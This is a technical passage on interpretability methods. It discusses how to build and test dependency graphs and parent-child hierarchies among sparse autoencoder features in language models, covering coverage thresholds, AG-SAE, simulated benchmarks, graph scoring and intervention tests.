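Checking the fields is enough here, but sometimes no pairwise statistic helps. Suppose the citation feature fires on 100 tokens, and legal text and numbers each fire on 70 of them. In one dictionary, legal text and numbers fire on the same 70 tokens and are silent on the other 30 because the citation feature has absorbed them. In another dictionary, they fire together on only 40 of the 100 tokens, and each fires without the other on 30 more. If legal text and numbers have the same individual and joint counts over the whole dataset in both dictionaries, then the counts match for every pair of features, so the correlations, partial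 correlations and Ising couplings are identical. Only the number of tokens on which all three features fire together, 70 in the first dictionary and 40 in the second, distinguishes the two cases.

### Parent-child graphs from firing rates

Most parent-child graphs start from activation coverage, the share of a child's tokens on which the parent also fires:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(p, c) = P(z_p > 0 \mid z_c > 0),$$

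where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the activations of the parent and the child. Coverage is asymmetric, and this gives the edge its direction. In the earlier example of 200 contract tokens among 2,000 legal ones, legal text covers 100 percent of the contracts feature, while contracts covers 10 percent of the legal-text feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* draws an arrow when coverage reaches 90 percent, giving more weight to inputs on which the child is stronger.

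High coverage is necessary for one feature to imply another, but it doesn't make the first a special case of the second. Very common features can cover many unrelated ones, and *Tree SAE* describes one that fires on about 20 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning. In a less obvious example, a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", fully covers a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", though the time feature fires only weakly on those words. Both examples come from an SAE that forces parents to cover their children, but a Matryoshka SAE, which doesn't, also had an unrelated pair with coverage of 0.98.

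This is why the paper adds its condition on decoder directions. To check it, the researchers train a linear classifier to detect when the child fires, take the classifier's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's concept, and compute

$$S_{res} = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the two decoder directions. A low score means that at least one of the two features contributes little to the concept. The time feature scores well with a feature for Monday and badly with the political one. But this condition isn't enough by itself either. A feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the Monday concept's direction even better than the time feature did, and it takes coverage to rule that feature out as the parent.

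Absorption causes the opposite error, because it can leave a true parent with almost no coverage. A parent can also be missing altogether, and then no rule for drawing edges can find it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE may learn "red triangle" as one feature and never learn "red" or "triangle".

### Training a tree

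Two designs build the hierarchy into training, and both allow each child only one parent. Tree SAE sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees 100 percent coverage. It also trains each layer of the tree, together with the layers above it, to reconstruct the input, which pushes a parent's direction toward its children's concepts. On GPT-2 Small, more of its parent-child pairs met both conditions than in three other kinds of SAE. However, many of its features never fire, and some pairs in the tree still fail the direction condition.

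*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a hierarchical SAE (HSAE) with four dictionaries of increasing size. Each feature's parent is the feature in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder direction. An extra loss pulls the parent's contribution to the reconstruction toward the sum of its children's, and training sometimes swaps one for the other. The 20 percent of features with the lowest similarity get no parent, and the rest always get one. The number of edges therefore depends on a setting and is weak evidence of how hierarchical the model's features are.

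### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* proposes a common set of requirements for such graphs and a way to measure each one without knowing the correct hierarchy.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are |
| Abstractness | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
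| Sibling similarity | How similar a parent's children are to one another |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

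As a check, the researchers applied the first three measures to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images with a known hierarchy of classes. The child was more specific than the parent on 94 percent of edges. They then compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from the image input of Gemma 4.

The features of an ordinary TopK SAE could already be arranged in a hierarchy. On CLIP, about a third of them entered the graph, where siblings were related and children were more specific than their parents. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels. A Matryoshka design that trains at several sparsity levels did best overall, with over 1,100 features at the third level or deeper. One of its trees put hens, roosters and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds. Another put swimming pools and billiards under "pool",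 probably because CLIP learned from captions.

Imposing a hierarchy didn't guarantee that it would be meaningful. In a design that assigns 16 children to each of 361 parents, the children fired consistently with their parents but often had no clear meaning. SAEs trained with matching pursuit produced no graph on CLIP, probably because the method stops similar features from firing together.

Absorption was the main obstacle throughout. The 90 percent threshold removes pairs in which the child stops the parent from firing, so it partly guarantees a high score for activation implication. The evaluation also found a milder form of absorption, in which both features fire but the parent weakens as the child strengthens. Many parents showed this pattern in every kind of SAE with a graph on CLIP. Matryoshka training reduced the severe form of absorption but not the mild one.

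The graphs also show why trees, which allow each child only one parent, are restrictive. The TopK graph for CLIP has about 3,000 arrows into fewer than 2,000 children, or about 1.5 parents per child. That figure may be too high because each arrow had to pass only a pairwise test, so a child with one real parent can easily be assigned a second that merely fires on the same images.

### Testing whole sets of parents

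The Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), from *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tests all of a child's parents together. A candidate set $P$ for child $c$ has to pass four tests:

1. **Coverage.** All the parents in $P$ fire together on at least 40 percent of the child's tokens.
2. **Support.** The parents' combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's, as measured by $S_{rep}$ below. The threshold comes from the scores of random and deliberately wrong parents, and is never below 0.01.
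3. **Comparison.** The support score of $P$ is at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set within $P$ and every other candidate set of the same size.
4. **Innovation.** The child adds something that its parents don't, as measured by $S_{inn}$.

The two scores are

$$S_{rep}(c,P)=1-\frac{E\big[\lVert z_c d_c-\sum_{p\in P} z_p d_p\rVert^2 \,\big|\, c \text{ fires}\big]}{E\big[\lVert z_c d_c\rVert^2 \,\big|\, c \text{ fires}\big]}, \qquad S_{inn}(c,P)=\frac{\mathcal E(P)-\mathcal E(P\cup\{c\})}{\mathcal E(\varnothing)}.$$

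Here $\mathcal E(S)$ is the error in reconstructing the whole activation vector from the features in $S$, on tokens where the child and all its parents fire. The innovation score must be at least 0.0003, mainly to rule out children that copy their parents.

Suppose the child contributes $u_1 + u_2 + v$ on every token where it fires, and two candidate parents contribute $u_1$ and $u_2$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With both parents, only $v$ is unexplained, so the support score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. With either parent alone, the score is 0.33. The child is assigned both parents because the pair scores higher than either one alone.

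AG-SAE accepts the parent sets that pass in order of support, skipping any that would create a cycle. It then retrains the dictionary with a loss that rewards features for meeting the same four criteria. Retraining also shifts the parts of a child's direction that belong to its parents back toward those parents, and adds features where the reconstruction has a persistent error. AG-SAE then selects every parent set again from scratch and repeats the process until little changes. One round of shifting directions reduced absorption in one SAE from 42 to 28 percent.

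The support test rejects a correct parent when the child's decoder direction has no component along the parent's. In the earlier dictionary without absorption, legal text and contracts had perpendicular directions and equal activations, so the score for legal text as the parent of contracts is 1 − 2 = −1. In general, the score for a single parent can't exceed the squared cosine between the two decoder directions, so any pair with a cosine below 0.1 fails. *Tree SAE* reports a cosine of 0.06 for fully covered pairs in a TopK SAE. AG-SAE therefore finds specialization only where the directions overlap, either because of partial absorption or because the network itself represents the two concepts in similar directions.

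A child can also lose a parent altogether if the dictionary contains two identical copies of that parent, because the sets with one copy or the other tie and neither wins by 0.001. As with the dependency graph, small differences between near-duplicates can decide which one gets the edge.

### What 24 features can show

The toy test has 24 features. Eight have no parents, eight have one and eight have two, and a child can fire only when all its parents do. The test also includes 32 decoys specified in advance. Four are features that merely correlate with a child, 12 are more distant ancestors, and 16 are one parent taken alone from a true two-parent set. AG-SAE recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 decoys.

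An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features, so finding the right features does not guarantee finding how they relate. HSAE correctly identified 10 parent sets and Tree SAE identified eight. Both methods allow only one parent per child, so neither could have identified more than 16.

This result, from a single generated dataset, shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. The data had no added noise, no more features than dimensions, and an average of about 1.4 active features at a time. Related features also had correlated directions, which the support test requires.

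The toy also provides little evidence about searching a large dictionary. A child has about 2,000 possible sets of up to three parents with 24 features, but nearly five trillion with 30,720. On real models, AG-SAE first narrows the options to 12 candidates per child, which leaves 298 sets to compare. A true parent outside those 12 cannot be selected, which is the same risk that screening poses for the lasso.

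### The graph for Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and four dictionaries with 30,720 features in total. In the final graph, 65 percent of the features have neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 that have parents, 5,421 have one and 1,670 (24 percent) have two or three. The share with several parents was 25 percent for the same model on biomedical abstracts and 33 percent for a Qwen model.

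One child feature fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents fire on appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties to a case. In a sample of 4.9 million tokens, the child fired on 484, and all three parents fired on 442 of those. The three parents fired together on six other tokens. The child fired on at most 38 percent of the tokens on which any one parent fired. The child therefore comes very close to requiring all three parents at once, though the researchers chose this example because it is easy to interpret.

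They then evaluated samples of edges on new text. The comparison graph takes an ordinary SAE and selects each parent separately.

| Edges that pass | AG-SAE, one parent | Ordinary SAE, one parent | AG-SAE, several parents | Ordinary SAE, several parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | 99.8% | 71.5% | 97.0% | 32.6% |
| Non-redundancy | 97.0% | 75.5% | 91.9% | 65.8% |
| Semantic validity | 76.9% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 58.3% |

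The first two measures closely resemble AG-SAE's own selection rules. Predictive validity measures whether the set of parents predicts the child's contribution better, again by a margin of 0.001, than every smaller set and the competing sets of the same size. It differs from the support test mainly in fitting a weight to each parent's contribution. Non-redundancy is the innovation test with a higher threshold. AG-SAE selects edges by these criteria and trains its features to meet them, so its high scores show that the relations hold on new tokens, but not that the criteria identify real specialization.

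Semantic validity is a more independent measure because a language model judges whether descriptions of the parents and child fit together without being told which method produced them, and its judgments play no part in training. AG-SAE still leads, but for children with several parents its lead is 17 points, compared with 64 on predictive validity. A pass rate for randomly chosen parents would make these scores easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of control when testing for hierarchy in SAE dictionaries. They choose a statistic using some families of related words, then apply it unchanged to new families and to versions with randomized siblings.

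The most informative comparison used the same dictionary and candidate parents for both methods. When parents were selected one at a time, 34.8 percent of the multi-parent sets had predictive validity, compared with 66.1 percent when whole sets were judged. Some improvement was inevitable because the second method selects for the same property that the measure tests. Still, about two thirds of the sets built one parent at a time did not clearly outperform a smaller or different set on new text. Graphs built this way are therefore likely to contain many unnecessary parents.

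The paper also reports that AG-SAE's features have stronger effects on the model's output when researchers add or remove them. Those experiments used single features for the first letters of words, so they don't test the parent-child edges.

### Specialization is not conditional dependence

The edges in all these hierarchies represent specialization. None of the methods tests whether a child still helps predict its parent once every other feature is known, so their graphs can't be used as dependency graphs.

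A dependency graph and a hierarchy can connect different pairs of features. Suppose two sibling features for kinds of legal document each fire on 40 percent of legal tokens and never on the same token. Within legal text, their correlation is −0.67, so a dependency graph joins them with a strong negative edge. A hierarchy has no arrow between them because neither is a kind of the other. Conversely, if the dictionary has two identical legal-text features, a hierarchy based on coverage can show both as parents of each document feature, while the dependency graph may connect neither of them to that feature.

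A hierarchy is better than a dependency graph for finding every feature under a topic, for example to suppress them all, or for finding the cases that a general feature misses. A dependency graph is better suited to showing whether courts and rulings are linked beyond their shared topic, or which features tend to exclude one another, because a hierarchy can't show either. Most of the features that AG-SAE leaves isolated may still have many dependencies.

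A hierarchy can also improve a dependency graph by narrowing the choice of product terms. The product terms discussed earlier let a regression represent a joint requirement, but the Gemma dictionaries have about 470 million possible products of two features. AG-SAE's 1,239 two-parent sets are a much shorter list to start from.

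## Testing a graph against known answers and interventions

The toy test in *When Trees Are Not Enough* had a known answer, so it was possible to count the errors. Nobody knows the correct graph for the features of a real language model, but there are four main ways to test an estimated graph, and each can expose different errors.

| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
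| Prediction on new text | Edges due to sampling noise | Hidden causes and encoder errors |
| Simulated features with a known graph | Errors made by the estimator or the encoder | Anything in real activations that the simulation leaves out |
| Networks with a known circuit | Wrong edges between a network's components | Errors specific to SAE features |
| Interventions on features | Edges between layers that have no causal effect | Wrong edges within a layer |

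### Readable clusters and stable edges

A graph's edges can be wrong even when its clusters make sense or its edges reappear in new samples, though researchers often use these results to support a graph.

Whether a cluster makes sense depends on which features are in it, not on how they connect. In the earlier chain, the correct graph joins judges to legal text and legal text to contracts. A graph with a false edge between judges and contracts would group the same three features together, and so would a graph of plain co-firing.

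Resampling changes the tokens but not the model, SAE, corpus or estimator, so an error caused by any of those will recur. The lasso's false neighbour recurred for this reason in the earlier example where the irrepresentability condition failed.

### Prediction on new text

The simplest test is to estimate the graph on some documents and use it to make predictions on others. For each feature, a researcher uses its neighbours in the graph to predict whether it fires, then compares this prediction with one based only on the feature's firing rate. Edges that arose by chance won't improve predictions on the new documents.

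An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows why the documents have to be new. They used a lasso to predict whether a sentence is grammatical from 32,768 SAE features in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. At the best penalty, the predictions were right for 95.7 percent of the training sentences but only 72.8 percent of the test sentences. The heaviest shrinkage they tried reduced the coefficients almost to zero, and the predictions were still right for 69.1 percent of the test sentences, presumably because most of them are grammatical. The features therefore added less than four percentage points.

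Testing a graph's predictions can't reveal a hidden cause, because the edges that a hidden cause creates also improve prediction. In the earlier example of three features that share only a topic, each feature has a correlation of 0.49 with each of the others. Together, the other two explain 32 percent of its variance, on new text as well as old, although the features have no direct links.

### SynthSAEBench

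Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs on artificial data in which every feature's direction and activation is known. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 fire at a time. Individual features' firing rates range from 40 percent down to 0.05 percent.

To decide which features fire, the generator draws one Gaussian value per feature,

$$g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta}\odot\eta,$$

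and a feature fires if its value is above a threshold set by its firing rate. The vector $\epsilon$ holds a few random factors that all features share, $F$ sets how strongly each feature depends on each factor, and $\eta$ is independent noise scaled by $\sqrt{\delta}$. The generator then draws a strength for each firing feature, multiplies the feature's direction by it, and adds up the results to get an activation vector.

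Users can control correlation through the number of shared factors (25 by default) and the strength of their influence. They can also control the hierarchy, in which a child can fire only if its parent does. The standard version has 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

Even here, where every concept is a single direction, SAEs make many errors. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature detects. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activation vectors reached 0.97, so the vectors contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

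SynthSAEBench was designed to grade SAEs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether common quality scores track real quality. It is less suitable for grading dependency graphs, because a test of sparse estimation needs a sparse graph to recover, and the true graph here is dense. All the correlation outside the hierarchy comes from the shared factors, which are not among the features and so act as hidden causes. As a result, almost every pair of features is joined by an edge, though most of these edges are very weak.

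### Separating estimator error from encoder error

A simulation can keep the mixing step of SynthSAEBench and replace the way features fire. One possible procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a sparse graph, give each edge a coupling, and draw firing patterns from the resulting Ising model. Draw the strength of each firing feature independently.
2. Estimate a graph from these true activations.
3. Mix the features into activation vectors with fewer dimensions than features, and train an SAE on them.
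4. Match the SAE's features to the true ones.
5. Estimate a second graph from the true activations, using only the features that have a match.
6. Estimate a third graph from the SAE's activations for the matched features, on the same tokens and with the same rule for choosing the penalty.

Errors in the graph from step 2 come from the estimator, since that step doesn't use the SAE. Any new errors in step 5 come from features missing from the dictionary, which have become hidden causes. Any further errors in step 6 come from the encoder distorting the features the dictionary does contain.

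For example, in the chain of judges, legal text and contracts, the false edge between judges and contracts would appear in step 5 if the dictionary had no legal-text feature, but only in step 6 if it had a noisy one.

In the first step, the hierarchy should be part of the Ising model, with strong positive couplings between parents and children and negative ones between siblings. SynthSAEBench instead draws all the features and then switches off any child whose parent isn't firing. This hides whether the child would otherwise have fired, and that hidden value can link the child's other neighbours to one another.

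Matching features by direction alone is unreliable. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined SAE features whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.90 with a true feature's direction. In a well-trained SAE, 9 percent of them never fired when the true feature was present, and in a degraded SAE up to 77 percent never did. Matching should therefore also require similar activations. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three types of SAE against 3,200 known features, and they explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

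Running the simulation with no edges is also useful, because every edge in the estimated graph is then false. If the graph estimated from the true activations is empty but the one estimated from the SAE's activations is not, the encoder created the edges, for example through competition under TopK.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so a simulation may be easier than real data. Using the graph estimated from a real model as the known graph can make the simulation more realistic. If the same method can't recover that graph from a simulated sample of the same size, there is little reason to trust the original estimate. Recovering it would be weaker evidence, because the simulation would lack any hidden causes that affected the original data.

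### Scoring a graph against the truth

The usual score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) defines as the smallest number of edge edits needed to make two graphs match. For an undirected graph, it is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones. If the true graph is A–B–C and the estimate has the edges A–B and A–C, the SHD is 2.

An empty graph would also score 2, although it contains no information. If the true graph has $E$ edges, and the estimate finds $TP$ of them and adds $FP$ false ones, then

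$$\mathrm{SHD} = (E - TP) + FP.$$

An empty graph scores $E$, so an estimate beats it only if $TP$ is larger than $FP$, meaning more than half of its edges are correct. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with 20 nodes and 25 true edges, where an empty graph would have scored better than every method tested.

A random graph with the same number of edges is another useful baseline. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) generates one for each simulated dataset and reports how often the random graph's SHD is at least as good as the method's. This shows whether the method puts edges in the right places, beyond drawing a suitable number of them.

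Some benchmarks instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random missing one. This area can be close to 1 even when most of the edges in a graph are false. The earlier dictionary has 655,360 true edges among 8.6 billion pairs. A method that finds all of them and wrongly accepts only 0.1 percent of the other pairs has an area of at least 0.999 and a recall of 100 percent, but its precision is only about 7 percent, meaning that about 13 of every 14 edges it draws are false.

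### Networks with known circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers whose circuits are known. Most start from a short program, such as one that removes repeated words. The tool Tracr compiles the program into a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly, but most of the compiled network's weights are zero and it does not resemble a trained one.

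To get a more realistic network, Gupta and colleagues train a second one to follow the same circuit. They run it on one input while replacing one component's activation with the value it takes on another input. Training rewards the network for changing its output exactly as the compiled version would. It also penalizes any change in the output when the replaced component is outside the circuit, so the network can't do the task some other way.

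When Gupta and colleagues replaced components outside the known circuits with their average activations, the output almost never changed. But setting some of those components' activations to zero had a large effect. In one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output on 75 percent of inputs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

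These tests are on attention heads and other components, not SAE features. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs because each network performs only one task and so has few features.

### How CircuitLasso works

CircuitLasso predicts activations at later points in a network from activations at earlier ones. To connect SAE features in layer $i$ to those in a later layer $j$, it solves

$$\hat A_{ij} = \arg\min_{A}\;\lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1.$$

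$Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the features' activations, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. The first term is the total squared prediction error, and the second is the lasso penalty. Each nonzero entry in $\hat A_{ij}$ becomes an arrow from the earlier feature to the later one. The arrow means that the earlier feature improves a linear prediction of the later one, given the other features in layer $i$. CircuitLasso does not control for the other features in layer $j$, so its graph isn't a dependency graph of both layers together.

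When applied to a network's components, the method predicts each location from all earlier ones. It fixes every backward coefficient at zero, so the direction of each arrow comes from the order of computation rather than the data. This avoids a known weakness of simulated benchmarks, where some methods find the right order simply because later variables have larger variances.

Yin and colleagues do not claim that their graphs are identifiable, meaning that only one graph could have produced the data. Proofs of identifiability usually assume that no common cause is missing, that the noise terms are independent, and that the equations have the right form. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a language model, because information can bypass the modelled components, SAEs leave reconstruction error, and the computation is nonlinear. Yin and colleagues therefore call the result a "dependency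 skeleton" and warn against reading its weights as causal effects.

They also call the skeleton conservative, because the penalty removes weak links whether they are real or come from an omitted cause. This is true of weak links, but an omitted cause can also create strong ones, as in the chain without its legal-text feature.

### CircuitLasso on InterpBench

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a single gradient, and EAP-ig averages several gradients along a path between two inputs. They tested the methods on 16 InterpBench networks based on programs and one trained to identify which of two named people receives something. The precision and recall below pool all the edges in the 16 program-based networks.

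| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SHD, all 17 networks | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.61 | |
| Mean runtime | 16.3 s | 49.1 s | 33.7 s | |
| Mean SHD, 16 program-based networks | 2.35 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Missed edges per network | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 | 3.31 |
| False edges per network | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Precision | 76% | 75% | 56% | |
| Recall | 43% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

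CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. A nonlinear version reduced the mean SHD to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. The accuracy of all these methods is modest in absolute terms. The 16 program-based networks have only 3.3 true edges each on average, and CircuitLasso misses more than half of them. Its SHD is about 30 percent lower than that of an empty graph. (The average of 3.16 can't be compared with the empty graph's 3.31, because it includes the seventeenth network, where the figures imply about 16 errors.)

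The averages also hide large differences between networks. CircuitLasso beat the empty graph on 11 of the 16 networks and did no better on the other five. One of those five classifies a series of numbers as rising, falling or constant. CircuitLasso returned the same graph for it in all three trials, missing all three true edges and adding two false ones. EAP and EAP-ig made the same number of errors on this network, so the network itself may be unusual.

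### The link between "-self" and hunger

CircuitLasso's graph for SAE features has no known answer to compare with. Yin and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 Small from 8,551 sentences, with 32,768 features in each of 12 layers. Some of its paths are plausible, such as those connecting features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. But Yin and colleagues chose which features and parents to display partly for how easily people could interpret them, so the displayed paths are weak evidence of how accurate the rest are.

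One arrow runs from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this correlation spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In one such sentence, "He said that himself was hungry," the "-self" feature fires on "himself", before the word "hungry" appears. GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a hunger feature that fires on "hungry" can't have affected the "-self" feature there. Averaging over tokens discards this order, so it can't be used to rule out the arrow.

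Yin and colleagues also tested their circuits by ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what changes. The faithfulness score measures how much of the original prediction remains when only the circuit is kept, and should be close to 1. The completeness score measures how much remains when the circuit is removed, and should be close to 0.

In node ablation, researchers removed features inside GPT-2 itself. The circuits scored about as well as those from SHIFT, a method based on interventions. This is good evidence that the selected features matter for the prediction, but it doesn't test the arrows between them. Removing the same features would give the same score even if the graph had different arrows.

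Edge ablation set individual coefficients to zero in the linear model that CircuitLasso had fitted, not in GPT-2. A small share of the edges accounted for most of the prediction. But removing a large coefficient changes a linear model's prediction whether or not GPT-2 has the corresponding connection, so the arrow from hunger to "-self" could easily pass this test.

### What an intervention confirms between layers

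To test that arrow directly, a researcher could set the hunger feature to zero in layer 11, run the rest of GPT-2, and measure the "-self" feature in layer 12. If the "-self" feature did not change across many sentences, the arrow would be wrong as a claim about computation. If it did change, a shared topic could not explain the change, because the text stayed the same.

Tests of this kind can reject many of the links that activations suggest. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-160M for cases where a feature in layer 7 and a feature in the output of layer 8's feed-forward block seem to produce a third feature at the end of layer 8. They found 262,735 candidate triples by measuring which features were active together, then removed the feed-forward feature from each. The final feature changed by at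 least two standard deviations in 14.5 percent of the triples.

That cut-off is less strict than it sounds. If a feature fires with a strength of 1 on one token in 1,000, its standard deviation is only about 0.03, so a 6 percent change in its activation is enough to pass. The main test also left the layer 7 feature in place, so it did not confirm that feature's role. In a separate experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the layer 7 features from 4,096 highly ranked pairs, and the feed-forward feature changed strongly in 92 percent of them.

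A measured change may also come partly from the SAE. With a TopK encoder, a tiny change in a raw score can push a feature into or out of the top $k$. Li found that when the selection changes, the features that enter or leave account for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations. The median such feature's activation moves 6 to 10 times as far as its raw score. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, features that switch on or off account for only about 5 percent of the squared change. Comparing raw scores instead of activations avoids most of this problem.

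A path through five layers, like the ones for "-self", needs an end-to-end test, because confirming each arrow doesn't confirm the whole path. Li predicted the effect of an intervention across two blocks by converting the predicted change into SAE features at the middle layer and back. The error was at least 0.88, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Using the full activation vector throughout reduced the error to 0.053, because the SAE features leave out part of the change.

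The result can also depend on the text. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the direction of one feature at a time to the activations of four models. The same addition could push a model's output in different directions depending on the context, and could disturb unrelated features in later layers. An arrow meant to hold across a whole corpus should therefore be tested on many texts, including ones where the feature fires naturally.

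A missing effect is not conclusive either, because a network can have backup components. In later versions of InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues replaced many components outside the circuit at once during training to keep the network from learning to use one component when another was disturbed.

### Why interventions don't test edges within a layer

An edge in a dependency graph for one layer is a claim about which activations occur together in text, and changing a feature by hand doesn't test that claim. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction $d_a$ of feature A to the activation vector, then applies the encoder again. The raw score of feature B changes by

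$$\Delta p_B = \alpha\, e_B \cdot d_a,$$

where $e_B$ is B's encoder direction. The result depends only on the SAE's weights and is the same on every token.

If the features for courts and rulings have perpendicular directions, adding one doesn't change the other's score, even if the two are strongly dependent given all the other features. If $e_B$ points partly along $d_a$, adding A raises B's score, even if the two are independent in text. Setting A's entry in the list of SAE activations to zero is no more useful, because B's entry doesn't change.

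Measuring the effects of features in a later layer doesn't establish whether those features depend on each other. The features for courts and rulings could be independent and still influence the same later feature, or they could be dependent but have no later effect in common.

Interventions on an earlier layer can provide indirect evidence about why an edge appears. If a researcher suspects that an earlier legal-text feature creates the edge between judges and contracts, they can remove the legal-text feature on every token and re-estimate the later layer's graph. If the edge disappears, this supports the suspicion, although the new graph describes an altered model.

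Testing the edges requires conditional independence tests on new text. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) describes a method for directed graphs that could be adapted. The method counts how many of the independences implied by a graph fail in the data, then compares this count with those for the same graph with its node names shuffled. Shuffling keeps the number of implied independences the same, so a graph can't do well just by implying very few. In the paper's experiments, graphs from experts and from algorithms often did no better than the shuffled versions.

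A dependency graph implies that each feature is independent of its non-neighbours once its neighbours are known. When shuffling the graph for comparison, it would make sense to swap names only between features with similar firing rates, because tests on rare features seldom detect a violation of these independences. If the original graph had fewer violations than the shuffled ones, that would show that the graph as a whole captures some real conditional dependence. A claim about a single edge still needs its own test, such as a debiased estimate on documents not used to build the graph.
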